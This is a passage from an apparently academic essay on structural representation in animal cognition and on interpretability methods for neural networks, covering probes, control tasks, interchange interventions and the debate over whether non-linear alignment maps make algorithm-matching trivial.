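Most resemblance theorists now accept some version of this requirement. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, say that a structural representation explains behaviour when:

1. a system performs some task, such as finding its way to a place;
2. the outcome depends on a mechanism with a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task;
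3. success depends on how closely the component resembles those things.

The asteroids fail the second condition because they are irrelevant to anything the frog does. The third condition rules out a match that has a relevant target but doesn't contribute to the animal's success at a task, such as a match between the shades of a rat's cells and the layout of its surroundings.

The conditions also allow for error. Suppose a rat learns one maze and we then put it in another. Lee and Calder distinguish the old maze, which the rat's map describes, from the new maze, to which the rat is applying it. The map is accurate to the extent that the two mazes match. If they differ in only one corridor, the rat will do well until it needs that corridor.

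### Where tasks come from

All this assumes that the rat has a task. According to Morgan, William Ramsey holds that the task comes from whatever scientists are trying to explain. If they want to know how a rat gets home, its map represents its surroundings and not some group of stars in Andromeda. Morgan objects that, on this view, rats' maps were not about anything in particular until someone studied the rats.

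Shea (2018) instead derives a system's tasks from its history. Williams describes the three processes that Shea thinks can create them. The first is natural selection. Frogs that caught food left more descendants, so the tendency to catch it spread. The second is persistence. An animal that feeds itself survives longer, and so do its habits. The third is learning from feedback, as when a reward makes a rat more likely to repeat the turn that led to it. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to produce or strengthen the behaviour in the past.

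The reason a behaviour spread can distinguish between descriptions that fit the same behaviour. Frogs snap at little black flying things, but the habit spread because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. A frog that swallows a speck of soot has therefore failed, even though it caught a little black flying thing.

Oddly, the account implies that if an exact copy of a frog formed by accident this morning, it would have no tasks until its snapping had helped keep it alive or feedback had reinforced the snapping. Yet the copy would catch flies as well as any other frog. The account is also harder to apply to language models, because their training fits several descriptions of what they are supposed to do. But for ordinary animals, it provides a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

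### Millikan's mapping rule

Ruth Millikan had already combined history with a mapping requirement in 1984. Shea (2013) explains in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that, in her theory, one part of a system, the producer, makes signals and another part, the consumer, acts on them. Evolution has adapted the two to work together. Among bees, the producer is the dancer and the consumers are the bees that follow the dance.

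To find out what a bee's dance indicates, we ask what had to be true for the followers' response to help them survive and reproduce. For example, when a dance was at 84 degrees to the vertical, flying at 84 degrees to the direction of the sun helped if there was nectar there. Millikan requires the explanation of why the response helped to involve a definite rule that maps dances onto places.

Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that some such rule always exists, because isomorphisms are easy to find. Shea replies that Millikan's theory doesn't rely on the mere existence of a rule to explain anything. Evolution selects one of the possible rules, and the others don't matter.

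This defence of Millikan is bad news for resemblance theorists. Shea compares two invented codes for the distance to nectar:

| Waggles in the dance | Distance in the regular code | Distance in the scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code follows no simple rule, but bees would find just as much nectar with it if dancers and followers both used it. The bees' history would then give each dance the meaning in the last column. Both codes are isomorphisms, because any code that assigns a different distance to each dance is an isomorphism under some relation.

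The regular code has the advantage of covering new dances. Six waggles would mean 50 metres, while the scrambled list has no sixth entry. Shea also thinks regular codes are easier for nature to produce. But the bees respond to each dance separately, so neither advantage makes the resemblance between dances and distances the source of the dances' meaning.

Shea thinks maps can be different, because someone who measures routes on a map of Oxford relies on the spacing of the marks as well as what each mark stands for. To find out whether an animal does something similar, we need to separate these two kinds of reliance.

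### Changing the degree of match

Artiga describes a test of whether the match explains success, which he takes from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea. We strengthen or weaken the match between the relations among the vehicles and the relations among the items they are paired with, and see whether the system succeeds more or less often. Each vehicle must stay paired with the same item, or we would not know whether the change in success came from the match or from the new pairing.

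Artiga applies the test to a cell in a cricket's ear that detects the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when a bat is near as when there is none. We could define a match between this ratio and the ratio of ultrasound's frequency to that of ordinary noise. Suppose a drug then changes the cell's ratio from 50 to 100, but the cell still switches on when a bat is near and off when there is none. The cricket would still escape as often as before, so it was not using the match.

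The map of the retina in the visual cortex may fail the same test. One hypothesis is that the map is laid out this way because it keeps the connections between cells short, which saves energy. If that is the only reason, we could move the cells around without changing what they respond to or what they affect, and the animal would see just as well.

A rat that compares routes would meet this requirement. Suppose four routes to food are 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres long. The rat replays each one as a sequence of firing cells, and the replays take 200, 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds. It always takes the route with the shorter replay, and over time it faces each of the six possible pairs of routes equally often. At first it chooses the shorter route every time.

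If we weaken a connection so that the replay of the 20-metre route takes 350 milliseconds, the rat gets one of the six pairs wrong. It gets two wrong at 450 milliseconds and three wrong at 550. Every cell still fires in its own place, and only the relations between replays have changed. The rat's success falls as the match gets worse.

However, success doesn't depend on every aspect of the match. Replays of 200, 210, 220 and 230 milliseconds would badly distort the differences in length, but they would still serve this rat perfectly because it needs only the order. If it also had to judge whether it had enough energy for a journey, the distortion would matter. Facchin similarly argues that paper maps get better as they resemble the terrain more closely, but only up to a point, because a full-sized copy would be useless. The third condition should therefore apply only to the relations the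 task requires. This also helps to settle what the replays represent, since the rat's choices give us no reason to say they represent exact lengths.

### Does resemblance do any work?

If history determines the target and causal sensitivity determines the relation between the vehicles, resemblance may have no further role. It has none in the dance codes, and Artiga argues that the same may be true of the cases resemblance theorists like best.

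He considers increasingly strict definitions of structural representation. The loosest requires only that a match explain how the system uses its vehicles, and even the cricket's cell meets it. Stricter ones require the system to use relations between vehicles, to have a component sensitive to those relations, to perform several kinds of calculation on the vehicles, and finally to use them offline. The rat's map meets them all.

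Artiga suspects that the added conditions make the map a clear case of representation. An animal that can plan a journey to food it cannot see is dealing with something absent, which is a good reason to say that it represents the food, whether or not its brain states resemble anything. The cricket's cell has a structural correspondence too, but many people would hardly call it a representation.

The comparison with the cricket is weaker than it looks. The cricket's cell and the rat's map both have a structural correspondence, but by Artiga's own test only the rat depends on the match between relations. Resemblance theorists care about that dependence.

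Artiga's better example is bees that learn to associate a colour with nectar. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees there learn to look for pink, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to look for yellow. When the paint wears off, the first group does worse, because the link between pink and nectar in their brains no longer corresponds to a lasting link in the world. This mechanism passes the test, although it may consist of just two connected detectors. A mechanism can therefore use a match between relations without being much like a map. That is a problem for anyone who thinks that using such a match makes a mechanism a clear case of representation, but the bees' success still depends on the match.

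### Maps and indicators

An *indicator*, or receptor, is a state that reliably occurs with something else, as smoke occurs with fire. Ramsey denies that this is enough to make a state a representation. The position of a gun's firing pin depends on the position of the trigger, but nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger. If structural representations are just indicators, Ramsey has to give up either this view of indicators or his view that structural representations are genuine representations.

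Morgan argues that structural representations are no different from receptors, because anything that meets the conditions for one meets the conditions for the other. He thinks we see a difference because we confuse structural representations with the mental models that people use when they remember or imagine things. Structural representations, he argues, occur even in plants, so they are not distinctively mental.

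Indicators and maps might overlap. Morgan discusses Randy Gallistel's account, which requires a homomorphism that guides behaviour and also requires changes in the target to cause changes in the vehicles. A system that meets the second requirement will vary with its target, as an indicator does, but it can still be useful as a map. If a publisher corrects a road map whenever a road changes, the map varies with the roads, but drivers also rely on the distances between its marks.

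In 2021, Facchin argued for the same conclusion as Morgan. As Lee and Calder explain, his case relies on relations in time. A thermostat contains a metal strip that changes shape with the temperature. The order of the strip's shapes matches the order of the temperatures in the room, and the thermostat works only if this match holds. Some indicators can also work offline and respond to their own errors, so they seem to meet every condition that resemblance theorists have proposed.

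Lee and Calder accept Facchin's examples for the sake of argument. They suggest that the difference may be one of degree, as Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) hold, since a rat's map has a much richer structure than a thermostat. They also suggest that resemblance theorists could instead accept that a few indicators are representations. This would not make everything a representation, because a single neuron that fires at a stimulus would still not qualify.

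There is also a more direct reply to the thermostat example. If each shape of the strip occurs only at its own temperature, the shapes must occur in the same order as the temperatures. Artiga's test requires us to disturb the order while keeping each shape paired with its temperature, which we can't do here. The match in time therefore explains nothing about the heating that the pairing doesn't already explain. In the rat, by contrast, we could change the time between two cells' firing in a replay while keeping each cell paired with its place.

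### What graded resemblance explains

Resemblance theorists can answer the objection that resemblance is idle by distinguishing what determines a representation's target from what explains success. A locksmith's order determines which lock a key is for, but the key's shape explains why it opens that lock. Similarly, evolution or learning may determine that a rat's map is for finding food in its surroundings, while the match between the map and the surroundings explains how often the rat succeeds.

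Graded success alone would not be enough to support this answer. Suppose bees use the scrambled code and we change how the followers respond to one of the five dances. The followers will now go wrong for one dance in five, and if we change two responses, they will go wrong for two in five. Their success falls as the number of correct pairings falls, even though they never use a relation between dances.

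We can also tell the cases apart by making the opposite change, altering all the vehicles but preserving the relevant relation between them. If every replay in the rat's brain takes twice as long, the rat still picks the shortest route, because its choice depends on the order of the replays' durations, which stays the same. If both firing rates in the cricket's ear fall by half, the ratio between them is still 50, but the cricket may no longer respond to bats, because its response depends on the rates themselves and the higher one may now be too low to trigger an escape.

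As a critic could point out, each of the rat's choices depends on just one pair of replays, so the overall degree of match is only a tally of correct pairs. But even a single choice depends on a relation between two replays, since each could take almost any length of time as long as the other took longer or shorter, as required. The tally explains why one rat does better than another over many choices.

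The answer therefore works for systems that compare or combine their vehicles, but not for systems that respond to vehicles one at a time. It also gives resemblance a smaller role than Cummins did, because resemblance explains success at a task but something else has to determine what the task is.

This requirement may still not explain why there is any content at all. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto (2019), whom Lee and Calder discuss, accept that structural similarities help produce successful behaviour. They object that our ability to make true or false claims from a similarity between two things doesn't show that one of them is about the other. Lee and Calder reply that calling a map accurate or inaccurate describes how the map, the surroundings and the animal's success are connected. They add that if critics want to keep the word "content" for something more, they can call this "schmontent",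 and cognitive science would lose almost nothing. This is a good defence of the explanations, but it won't satisfy someone who wanted to know how a brain state can be about something in the full sense.

### Targets that one task cannot separate

Some rival targets are easy to exclude. If researchers draw an accurate plan of a rat's arena, the rat's cells match both the plan and the arena. But they match the plan only because the cells and the plan each match the arena. Moving a wall in the arena affects the rat, but changing the plan doesn't.

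The requirement is harder to apply when both rivals, here length and walking time, matter. Suppose that in the rat's past, longer routes always took longer to walk. Its replays then match both the routes' lengths and their walking times. A muddy route of 30 metres might take longer than a dry one of 40 metres, but if the rat and its ancestors never met mud, none of their choices could have separated length from time. If we introduced mud now and the rat took the muddy route, this would show that its replays follow length, but not whether it had made a mistake. That depends on whether its way of choosing routes survived because it saved distance or because it saved time.

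Sometimes we can answer this from the causal history. If slower rats were more likely to meet a predator, and distance made no difference except through time, then time is the better candidate. But shorter routes may also have helped by saving energy. Similarly, we can learn from history that the frog's task is catching flies rather than little black things, but "catching flies" and "catching food" both describe what kept frogs alive. Where two descriptions explain past success equally well, we can't use the requirement to choose between them.

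### Symmetric structures

Even when we know the target, there may be several equally good ways to match the vehicles with the things in it. Shea describes a children's music class in which parents and children sit in a circle. Four children and four parents can be paired in 24 ways. If each child's left-hand neighbour has to be paired with the left-hand neighbour of that child's partner, only four pairings remain. Given one of them, we get the other three by shifting every child's partner one, two or three places round the circle. Only one of these pairings matches the children with their own parents, and we can't identify it from the seating order alone.

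The rat's ring of five places has the same problem. If only the links between places count, there are ten ways to match the cells with the places. Fixing which cell goes with the nest leaves two, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, and fixing the cell for the food as well leaves one. A rat whose cells fire in particular places has these fixed points. Differences in path length could also rule out the extra matches.

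But this requirement can leave some symmetries in place. Suppose two burrows lie at the same distance from the food and connect to nothing else. The rat has a cell for each, but neither cell has ever fired in a burrow. If we swap which burrow we say each cell stands for, every relation still matches and the rat's routes are just as short. For one of the cells to stand for the burrow on the left, the rat needs something besides the distances, such as a link between that cell and turning left.

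## How freely probes and alignment maps may match a network to a target

A place cell that has never fired in either burrow could stand for either one. Researchers studying artificial networks rarely face this ambiguity, because they choose the inputs. If they give a language model the name "Rome" and record a layer's activations, they pair that pattern with Rome. As we saw, fixing the pairing makes an accidental match much less likely. But researchers usually train a function to find a relation among the activations instead of choosing one in advance, and this restores much of the freedom that fixing the pairing removed.

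### Fitting invented coordinates exactly

A *probe* is a separate model trained to read a chosen property off a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results. If we want a linear probe to output 7 for the two-unit layer's state *a* = (3, 1) and 8 for its state *b* = (2, 4), we can use weights of 2 and 1, since 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. Other weights can give any other pair of outputs for *a* and *b*. But with weights of 2 and 1, the outputs for *c* = (1, 3) and *d* = (4, 2) have to be 5 and 10.

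Now suppose a layer has 4,096 units, and a researcher records its activations for 1,000 cities. Each city gives one equation, which requires the weighted sum of its activations to equal its latitude. There are 1,000 equations and 4,096 unknown weights. If the activation vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any list of latitudes. Let *H* be the table of activations, with one row per city and one column per unit, and let *y* be the list of latitudes. One solution is

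*w* = *H*<sup>T</sup>(*HH*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*y*,

because multiplying it by *H* gives *y* back. The inverse exists exactly when the rows of *H* are independent. There are infinitely many other solutions, which form a space of 3,096 dimensions.

The formula works even if the latitudes are false. The researcher could invent a latitude and longitude for each of the 1,000 cities so that the points spell out a word, and two linear probes would recover those coordinates from the network's activations without error. This is the push-through construction again, with weights instead of a list of pairs. "Has a higher reading than" matches "further north than" because we used the latitudes to choose the weights.

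Vectors in a large layer can easily be independent. If we drew 1,000 vectors at random from a continuous distribution over 4,096 dimensions, they would be independent with probability 1. The earlier three-unit patterns for Paris, Berlin and Warsaw are not independent, because they lie on a straight line. Berlin is five-eighths of the way from Paris to Warsaw, so every linear probe must put Berlin's reading five-eighths of the way from Paris's reading to Warsaw's. Invented coordinates usually wouldn't have this spacing, so no linear probe could match them exactly.

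The problem shrinks only gradually as the number of cities rises above the number of units. With 4,096 units and 8,000 cities assigned random latitudes, a linear probe with a constant term can no longer fit every latitude exactly, but on average it still accounts for 4,096/7,999, or about 51 per cent, of the variation in the latitudes used to train it.

A good fit to the training cities is therefore no evidence of a map. The researcher has to withhold some cities, say 200 of the 1,000, train the probe on the other 800, and test how well it places the 200. If the coordinates are random, the 800 carry no information about the 200, and the probe can do no better than chance. If the coordinates are real and the probe places the withheld cities well, the network's activations must vary with location in a way that holds beyond the cities used to train the probe.

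### Random labels and untrained networks

A probe can do well on new data by using a shortcut. For example, it can label "walk" a verb by recognising the word, without any information about its role in the sentence. To measure how much a probe depends on memorising words, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows their method, which assigns each distinct word a random part of speech and then relabels the whole text accordingly. "Walk" might then count as an adjective wherever it appears.

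*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If two probes label 95 per cent of words correctly on the real task, but one scores 90 per cent on the control task's random labels and the other 60 per cent, their selectivities are 5 and 35 points. The first probe could have got most of its score by memorising each word's label.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers and were more selective. They also found that probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate as probes on a baseline of random representations, but much more selective. Judging by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added almost nothing.

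A random baseline can score well because an untrained network preserves the information in its input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. A powerful enough probe can recover the input from these activations and do the task itself. So if a probe does equally well on a trained and an untrained network, its success is no evidence that the trained network learned anything relevant.

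Some recent probes have passed such checks easily. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports on small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. On the odd-or-even task, the real probes were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels were within 0.2 percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The weakest real probe, for a transformer that tracked the order of three objects, reached 93.8 per cent, against a baseline of 17.7 per cent.

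A control has to leave a probe the same shortcut that the real data offers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate internal states that lead to success on a question from those that lead to failure. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On average, the real probes beat the control by 0.284 for the model LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

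High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to be, because a control task tests for one shortcut and a probe may use another. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which makes the control task unlike the real one.

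Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random labels. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that when a random model replaced the trained one, accuracy on a control task fell substantially for all three probing methods it compared. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can use the representation to tell words apart.

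Random location labels add little to the test on withheld cities if each city appears only once, because no probe can predict a random location it hasn't seen. A more useful control would give each country a random location and move all its cities there together. A probe's success on this control would show how well it can do by recognising countries.

### Swapping parts of an activation

Even a selective probe shows only that we can read a property off the activations, but we earlier required the system itself to depend on the relevant relation. Researchers test for this dependence by intervening on an internal state and observing the effects downstream. To describe what effects to expect, they compare the network with an algorithm whose steps they understand.

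Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. For A, A, B, C the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. For D, E, B, C the answer is yes, because neither pair matches. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

An *interchange intervention* takes an intermediate result from one input, the source, and inserts it into the calculation for another, the base. If the base is A, A, B, C and the source is D, E, F, F, we can replace the base's first result, "matched", with the source's "unmatched", which changes the algorithm's answer from no to yes. If the network works in the same way, copying the right part of its activations from the source to the base should change its answer too.

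But the right part may not be a group of units. An *alignment map* translates a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables without losing information, and we assign some of these variables to a step of the algorithm. If φ is the map and *h* and *h*′ are the base's and source's activations, we copy the assigned variables from φ(*h*′) into φ(*h*), apply φ<sup>−1</sup> to the result, and run the rest of the network from there.

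For example, let φ turn two activations into their sum and difference, and assign the sum to the step we want to test. If the base has activations (3, 1), its sum is 4 and its difference is 2. If the source has activations (2, 4), its sum is 6. Replacing the base's sum with the source's and keeping the base's difference gives new activations of (4, 2), so neither unit has the value it had in the source.

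Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method for finding such maps, called distributed alignment search. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of new test swaps on which they match. In the original method, φ was a rotation of the activation space, which is a linear map. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, doesn't require φ to be linear, so Sutter and colleagues asked what would happen if φ could be any function with an inverse.

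### Any algorithm that gives the right answers

Their answer is a theorem: if a network solves a task, and an algorithm solves the same task, there is an alignment map under which the network responds to every permitted swap just as the algorithm does. The permitted swaps insert only values that the network would produce for some input, perhaps after other such swaps. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

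1. The possible inputs can be arranged in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it as the clear winner.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

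The second assumption is *injectivity* in the input and the third is *surjectivity* onto the output. Neither holds for every network, since some layers merge different inputs and some language models cannot produce every word in their vocabulary. But Sutter and colleagues tested 1,280,000 inputs on the small network in their experiments and found no two with the same activations. They also cite work suggesting that real language models can produce almost all their outputs.

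The proof is easiest to follow for one step of an algorithm in one layer. We first give each input's activations a code in which every number on its own identifies the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Suppose the layer has two units, and φ gives the base the code (17, 17) and the source the code (42, 42). We assign the first number in each code to the algorithm's step. Since 42 identifies the source, we can use a table to look up the algorithm's intermediate result for that input.

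Swapping the first number gives (42, 17), which is not the code of any input. This mixed code identifies the source and the base, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer after the corresponding swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give this answer. There are uncountably many of them, because small changes to those activations don't alter the answer. We define φ<sup>−1</sup> to send (42, 17) to one of these activations that we haven't used yet. We can do this for every mixed code because there are only countably many. For a larger algorithm, we repeat the procedure layer by layer and use the spare variables to carry forward the earlier results.

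The network then gives the algorithm's answer after every swap because we used the algorithm to define the map, just as Newman's construction works backwards from its target. We have no reason to think the network was following the algorithm before.

The fifth assumption is needed because the map can't improve the network's ordinary answers. If we swap nothing, φ<sup>−1</sup> undoes φ, and the network continues as before. The theorem therefore implies only that a network's correct answers are compatible with every algorithm that would give them, even if we can intervene. It doesn't imply that a network that plays chess also implements a tax calculator.

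Putnam's rock did not implement an automaton because it failed the test of what would have happened in other circumstances. The network passes a test of that kind for the permitted swaps. But the map in the proof would fail Shea's condition that a relation must exist independently of how later processing responds to it. We decided where to send (42, 17) by looking at what the later layers do with each pattern of activations, and the mixed codes have nothing in common except what the later layers do with them.

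### Experiments on trained and random networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used the units as they are, the next were linear, and the most complex were non-linear maps built from reversible networks, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

Their first network had three layers of 16 units and solved the task of comparing two pairs of items, where each item was a list of four numbers. When they tested for the algorithm that checks both pairs, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the results disappeared.

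They then tried a version of the network with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Their most complex map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give about 50. As they trained the network, simpler maps began to work too.

One candidate algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, was harder to match. All the maps scored about 50 per cent on it, even on the swaps used to train them. When the researchers cut the training set from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, a non-linear map got over 99 per cent of those 1,000 right. They concluded that a suitable map exists but was probably too complicated for their reversible networks to capture in full.

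The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The task, indirect object identification, uses texts that name two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describe Kristi giving something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate result is whether the giver was named first or second, which it uses to pick the other person.

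Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved 100 per cent intervention accuracy at all four sizes on models with random weights, which had learned nothing about givers or English. Oddly, the two smaller models scored lower after training than before.

Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model throughout training. It began to manage the task after about 3,000 steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

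The random models can score highly even though they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The swaps combine parts of two activations, and a flexible map can send the combination to whichever activation produces the required output, so it matters little whether the network could have answered the original question. During training, the error of the map for the smallest random model stayed level for about 2,000 steps and then fell suddenly, which hints that the map itself was learning the task.

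These results suggest that intervening on a neural network is not enough to answer the objection that isomorphisms are too easy to find. An intervention shows that the network's output depends on what we changed. But if the map is unrestricted, we can choose what to change for each pair of inputs so that the output matches the algorithm's. A successful intervention is therefore evidence that the network implements the algorithm only if the map is restricted in some way.

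### Limiting the map to linear functions

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. Besides being convenient, they detect properties that the rest of the network can easily use, because the next layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, as a linear map does. A property that only a deep probe can extract may be of no use to the network.

Linear maps also did better in an experiment where the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Let *P*, *Q* and *R* each be the claim that a certain pair of items match. The task is to decide whether at least one of "*P* and *Q*" and "*Q* and *R*" is true. One algorithm works out these two combinations and joins them with "or". Another works out *Q* and "*P* or *R*", and joins them with "and". The two always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and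 others to use the second, then tested each network for both algorithms.

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | Perfect or nearly so | Nearly perfect |
| First | Second | About 75% | Nearly perfect |
| Second | Second | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect |
| Second | First | About 65% | Perfect |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two algorithms. But the test favoured linear maps, because training had forced each network to store its intermediate results in particular units. A network that developed its own way of storing them might be harder to read.

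Evidence suggests that some networks use other formats. Sutter and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Róbert Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's place in the sequence by the vector's size. Two occurrences of the same symbol lay along the same line, so no rotation could give each its own variable.

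They also cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix, but these are weaker evidence against linear maps. A weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates can rise for at most five days in a row, so it can't rise steadily from Monday to Sunday. But a linear map can assign both coordinates to the variable "day" and swap them together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that some features need several dimensions, but say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear format in a large language model trained in the usual way. However, most searches have used linear tools, which would tend to miss one.

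Requiring a probe or map to be linear is also less strict than it sounds. The probe that fitted invented coordinates to 1,000 cities was linear. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps performed part of the task themselves. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a linear subspace can alter a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Others have replied that whether such effects are illusions depends on how one evaluates the method and defines a cause.

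### Preferring simple maps

We could allow non-linear maps but count their complexity against them. In the Pythia experiments, the random model needed a deep map, while the trained model needed only a shallow one. Training had evidently changed something about the model, although the deepest map gave the same score before and after.

A linear probe for latitude has 4,096 weights, so writing down the probe takes more numbers than listing the latitudes of 1,000 cities. Fitting all 1,000 is therefore little evidence about how the activations are arranged. If the same weights gave accurate latitudes for 100,000 cities, the probe would be a far shorter description than the list, and its accuracy would be hard to explain unless the activations were arranged by latitude.

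However, this, like Lewis's degrees of naturalness, gives us no sharp boundary between simple and complex maps. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we insist on linear maps, we may miss what a network is doing, but if we allow non-linear ones, we have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. They point out that probing researchers had the same argument and never settled it. Several proposed ways of measuring the trade-off, but we can't determine from a measurement alone how much complexity is too much.

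A comparison between networks is easier to defend. If a map of a given size works on a trained network but fails on a random one with the same architecture, we can conclude that training made a difference without knowing whether that size is acceptable in general.

### Testing on new data

The map in the proof needs a separate table entry for every combination of inputs, so it would be useless for inputs that weren't in the table. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. This suggests that we should trust a map only if it works on data it wasn't trained on.

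Their 100 per cent scores came from new sentences, but the names in those sentences also occurred in the training data. When they tested with different names, even their complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. This is the clearest difference they found between a model that had learned the task and one that hadn't, and it didn't show up when they followed the usual practice of withholding only sentences.

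However, new data don't always reveal the difference. In the experiments with pairs of items, each item was a list of random numbers, so almost every test item was new. The maps still scored over 80 per cent on random networks, and they matched both algorithms in networks trained to use only one. A flexible map can do this by learning a general method for checking whether two lists are equal and applying it to new lists. The names were probably harder because a random model gives each name an arbitrary pattern, so what the map learns about some names doesn't help with others.

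Geiger and colleagues make success on new cases central to their reply to the theorem. They accept that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They think this is a reasonable definition of implementation, because we can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to explain the behaviour we have already seen and also to predict what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training.

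For instance, suppose we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and faces by an algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. We should then expect the child to manage pairs of arrows as well. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong, or at least too broad. Geiger and colleagues think an algorithm will support such predictions only if the map uses states that are "native" to how the system works. As evidence that this is possible, they cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

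They also say that the strange maps were impossible to learn, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That matches the result for the algorithm that copies the first item, but Sutter and colleagues found working maps for most of the other algorithms, so the reply can't rely on such maps being unlearnable. Its stronger point is that a map's value depends on what it lets us predict.

This only moves the difficulty. If a network can implement an algorithm as easily as Geiger and colleagues allow, then knowing that it does adds little to knowing that it gets the right answers. The informative claim is that it implements the algorithm through its native states, but they define "native" only by the predictions that such states support. That may be enough for an engineer, but a resemblance theorist wants to know which structure the network has, and would have to explain why the states that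 support good predictions are also the ones that represent.

### Several explanations of one network

Even with a restricted map, more than one algorithm may fit. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. These results leave open what the network is computing and which of its states are the vehicles of representation.

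It is sometimes harmless for a network to match more than one algorithm. An algorithm that checks only the first pair separately, and does the rest in one step, is a less detailed version of the one that checks both pairs. A network can implement both, just as a city can match both a street plan and a plan of its districts. The problem is more serious when two algorithms compute different intermediate results, as the two for *P*, *Q* and *R* do. If both fit equally well, we can't say whether any state of the network stands for "*P* or *R*".

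Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows how little a match may tell us about what is stored. A circuit records whether the first pair of items match and computes the final answer directly from all four items, without checking the second pair separately. We can still work out whether the second pair match by comparing the circuit's record with its answer, so there is a map from this circuit to the algorithm that checks both pairs. To set the algorithm's first result to "matched", we have to fix the circuit's record and also rewire the part that computes the answer, so that it depends only on the second pair. The circuit then behaves as the algorithm would, but few people would say that it had been checking the second pair before the change.

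The choice between algorithms also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one combination of items, which it wrongly treats as matched. The ordinary algorithm fits the network almost perfectly, and an algorithm that includes the exception fits it exactly. If we always prefer the exact fit, the network has made no error, because it did what its algorithm requires. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network can misrepresent something only if we sometimes have reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits the network less well.

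## Board positions and street maps inside sequence models

The rules of a board game determine what is on every square after any list of moves, and a street plan determines where a driver is after any list of turns. Researchers have trained networks on moves or turns alone so that they can compare the networks' activations with the exact board position or location. For each claimed match, we can ask whether the researchers fixed the relation in advance, whether the network's processing depends on that relation, and whether the network does worse when the match gets worse.

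### A network trained on lists of moves

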